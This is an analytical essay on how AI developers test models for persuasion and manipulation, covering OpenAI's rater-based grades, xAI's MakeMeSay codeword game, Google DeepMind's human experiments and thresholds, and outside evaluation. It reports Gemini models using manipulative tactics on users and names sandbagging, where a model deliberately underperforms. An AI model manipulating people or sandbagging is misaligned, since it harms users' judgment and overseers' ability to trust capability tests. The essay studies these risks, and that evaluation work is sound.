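The Yale researchers tested GPT-5 in November 2025, three months after OpenAI released it. A developer can test a model before release, so the results can affect whether and how the company releases it. But some developers' tests rely on people's impressions of a message, or on a game played against another AI, and don't measure whether anyone changes their mind.

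### Ratings in place of changed minds

OpenAI's first policy for judging dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company graded each risk from low to critical. In 2024 it graded political persuasion by its o1 model as a medium risk. Chen and colleagues object that OpenAI based this grade mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive messages were, without experimental evidence that the messages changed attitudes.

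Someone who already wants a higher minimum wage may give a well-written argument for it the highest rating, even though it can't change their view much. Other raters may reward good style, or guess at what would persuade someone else. Suppose raters give 8 out of 10 to an eloquent message that repeats an argument everyone has heard, and 6 to a plain message that states a fact few people know. If an experiment then shows that the first message moves readers by 1 point and the second by 5, the raters gave the higher score to the less persuasive message.

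Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 review by O'Keefe and a 2024 study by Broockman and colleagues as evidence that perceived and actual effectiveness are rarely correlated. They conclude that a test like OpenAI's could greatly overstate or understate a model's persuasiveness. Because the error could go either way, simply lowering the result would not correct for it.

Anthropic avoided this problem in its 2024 study. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, for example that colleges should not pay athletes salaries, then read an argument by a person or an AI and rated the claim again. Chen and colleagues accept that this measures actual persuasion. Their criticisms, about repeat participants and comparisons across different claims, concerned only how the study compared AI with humans.

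That study is now more than two years old and does not establish whether Anthropic runs similar experiments on its current models.

### An AI as the listener

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a manipulation test with no human participants. It uses MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI developed, in which one AI tries to get another to say a secret codeword without saying the word itself. The attacker loses if the other AI guesses the codeword or has not said it after 15 turns.

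Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller xAI model. The earlier Grok 4 had won 13%. xAI calls the game "particularly simple" and concludes from the poor score that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

This conclusion is poorly supported because winning the game and changing someone's mind require different skills. A player has to steer the conversation toward a word while hiding the goal, whereas a chatbot can persuade people by openly giving them arguments. xAI describes the risk that a model could manipulate human beliefs on a large scale, and Grok 3 Mini's choice of words is a very indirect measure of that risk.

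A low score in MakeMeSay is poor evidence that a model can't persuade people. Grok 4 lost 87% of its MakeMeSay games, but in the August 2025 experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad.

With simulated listeners, a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight, repeat them for every new version of a model, and avoid exposing anyone to manipulation. These tests would be more useful if developers first checked them against results from people. A company could run the simulated test on several models that researchers have already tested on people, and see whether both tests rank the models' persuasiveness in the same order.

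### Google DeepMind's experiment with people

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a persuasion test with 610 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. 421 of them talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers also measured participants' willingness to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

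The flashcards are a tougher comparison than the neutral chats in many academic studies, because the control group also reads arguments. They suit the test because Google defines its threshold by the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. But reading a flashcard takes less effort than holding a conversation, so different kinds of people may drop out of the two groups.

Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, and the company found no significant difference between it and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test was too small to show that the two models were equally persuasive. If 421 people talked with each model, the margin of error for the difference between the models would be up to about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition.

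Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports another round of testing, in which the largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who show it divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the chatbot group divided by the odds in the flashcard group. Readers need to know the flashcard group's result to tell how many people the chatbot affected. The table shows what a ratio of 3.6 would mean for three invented flashcard group results.

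| Flashcard readers who changed their belief | Chatbot users who changed their belief | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 |
| 20% | 47% | 27 |
| 50% | 78% | 28 |

The company also counts how often its models use manipulative tactics in transcripts from the human experiment and in conversations where a second chatbot plays a user making a decision. Gemini 3 Pro used these tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help the user decide. The company found no evidence that this made it more effective.

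A count of manipulative tactics is therefore another poor measure of persuasion. It is still useful, because people who ask a chatbot for ordinary advice have reason to care how often it tries to manipulate them, even if it usually fails. Google DeepMind relies mainly on the human experiment to judge whether a model is near the threshold.

### From a test result to a release decision

Google defines its threshold in words, without a numerical cutoff. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

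A short experiment with paid participants can measure changes in beliefs but not severe harm. To estimate that harm, an AI developer would also need to know how many people would talk to a manipulative chatbot and what they would do afterward.

The company sets a lower "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. According to the published accounts of their tests, neither Gemini 3 Pro nor 3.1 Pro reached this threshold. The text does not give it as a number, so an outsider cannot tell how close an odds ratio of 3.6 came.

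If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and prepares a response. That usually means adding protections, but Google may instead raise the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger level. It makes sense to allow this because the first threshold may turn out to be too low, but the company deciding whether to raise it also wants to release the model.

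Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other companies already offer equally capable models with weak protections. This could apply to persuasion, since in the Yale experiments, models from all four companies tested could change political attitudes. Each company could then reasonably argue that its own model makes little difference, even if the combined risk is large.

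Canvassing researchers developed most of their safeguards to avoid overstating persuasion. A large effect is easier to publish and more attractive to donors, and LaCour fabricated one. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to understate persuasion, because a small effect lets it proceed.

In a safety test, the most serious weaknesses are those that can hide a real danger, such as a small sample, a weak prompt or a topic on which people rarely change their minds. Demand effects and the lack of a later follow-up matter less because they tend to make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is. King reports that in Google DeepMind's nine studies, AI was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A company that tested only health could get a reassuring result that did not apply to finance or politics.

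The effort put into making the chatbot persuasive matters for the same reason. The Gemini 3 Pro test used instructions and a list of techniques. A determined propagandist could also have a second AI select the most persuasive replies, as in the 2025 British study, so a worst-case test should include this.

If Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached the danger level, it applies protections in case it has. For persuasion, this rule will work only if the company looks at the upper end of the margin of error. If the danger level were an effect of 10 points and a test found 7, with a margin of error of 4, the estimate would be below the danger level, but the true effect could be 11.

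### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three other categories of risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company would no longer specifically evaluate models' persuasive capabilities, even though its recent models had reached the medium level.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations into misuse.

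This approach has some logic, because a propagandist has to reach many people to affect an election, and a company may be able to spot the accounts involved. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion even as a "research category", its term for possible severe risks that it is still learning to measure. Those categories included sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Mowshowitz had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of OpenAI's first framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Google DeepMind added persuasion to its framework five months after his objection.

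Rules about use cannot replace a measurement of what a model can do, and they depend on enforcement. In the Yale researchers' August 2025 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, like the other models, complied in every conversation when asked to persuade people. This shows that a user could get political persuasion from the model simply by asking, and OpenAI would have to notice any misuse after it had begun. OpenAI's rules may not forbid this kind of academic experiment, though, and honest argument is not necessarily manipulation.

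### What the companies disclose

Google DeepMind was still testing for manipulation in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to the subject, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes a section on independent external testing. The company may therefore have added safeguards since the experiment described above. Outside American companies and their subsidiaries, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of risk.

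The table compares tests by four developers. "Undisclosed" means the company's account of the test does not mention the safeguard. A dash means the point is not established.

| | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | xAI, Grok 4.20 (2026) | OpenAI, o1 (2024) | Anthropic, written arguments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company still test persuasion? | Yes, as of October 2026 | Yes, as of April 2026 | Not in its framework since April 2025 | – |
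| Main outcome | Beliefs, donations and petitions | Whether another AI says a codeword | Raters' impressions | Agreement with a claim |
| Human participants | 610 | None | – | – |
| Comparison | Flashcards | Earlier Grok model | – | Arguments written by people |
| Later follow-up | Undisclosed | Does not apply | – | – |
| Preregistration | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | – |
| Data release | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | – |
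| Outside review | Ethics review, and a separate test of harmful responses | Undisclosed for manipulation | – | – |

Google DeepMind has released all the materials other researchers need to run experiments like those in its nine published studies. This makes replication easier, but researchers cannot check the original results with the materials alone.

The outside review of Gemini 3 Pro was also narrow. An ethics committee run within Google DeepMind, but chaired and staffed by outside academics, approved the human experiment. Separately, outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found that it rarely gave overtly harmful responses. They did not test whether those responses changed anyone's mind.

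Short development schedules may explain some of the missing safeguards. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, and its report on Gemini 3.1 Pro came only about three months after its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Preregistration would cause almost no delay, but a five-week follow-up for every version would take up much of that time. The company could still base its decisions on the immediate effect, which is usually the largest, and publish the follow-up later.

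### Letting outsiders run the experiment

Canvassing organizations have long let academics evaluate their work. The organization supplies the canvassers and the script, while the researchers assign voters at random, survey them and publish the results. This arrangement produced two results that were unfavorable to the organizations involved: the null result on the Los Angeles LGBT Center's abortion canvass, and Kalla and Broockman's finding that Working America's canvassing had little effect close to a general election.

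The UK AI Security Institute has taken a similar role in AI. Its staff and their university colleagues preregistered their experiments, tested models from several companies and, in the 2026 comparison with human experts, contacted participants again months later. The institute does not sell a chatbot, so it would not have to delay a launch if a model proved persuasive. An outside body can also give every company's model the same test. The developers' own results can't be compared, because there is no way to convert an odds ratio against flashcards into a win rate in a word game.

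The Yale researchers also gave four companies' models the same test. They preregistered their analyses and had a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. But they measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, and they had to wait until the models were public. Such a test could affect a release only if the developer provided the model early. Google DeepMind already gave outside testers an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro for the 75,000 prompts, so it could give researchers similar access for an experiment with people.

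Independence also depends on who controls publication. Companies choose their outside testers, and Google DeepMind's report does not name the ones who examined manipulation. A tester who needs the company's permission to publish, or hopes for another contract, has a reason to soften their findings. The ad-testing company Swayable has a better arrangement, because its contracts let academics use its data whatever the results. An AI developer could agree to similar terms before the experiment starts, with exceptions only for details that would help someone misuse the model.

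An outside evaluator can also be wrong or dishonest. In the fabricated canvassing study, the Los Angeles LGBT Center ran real conversations, but the outside academic it relied on for the results made them up. Developers and evaluators should therefore be able to check each other's work. The developer could keep its own logs of the model's conversations while the evaluator holds the survey answers, and a third party could confirm that the two sets of records match.
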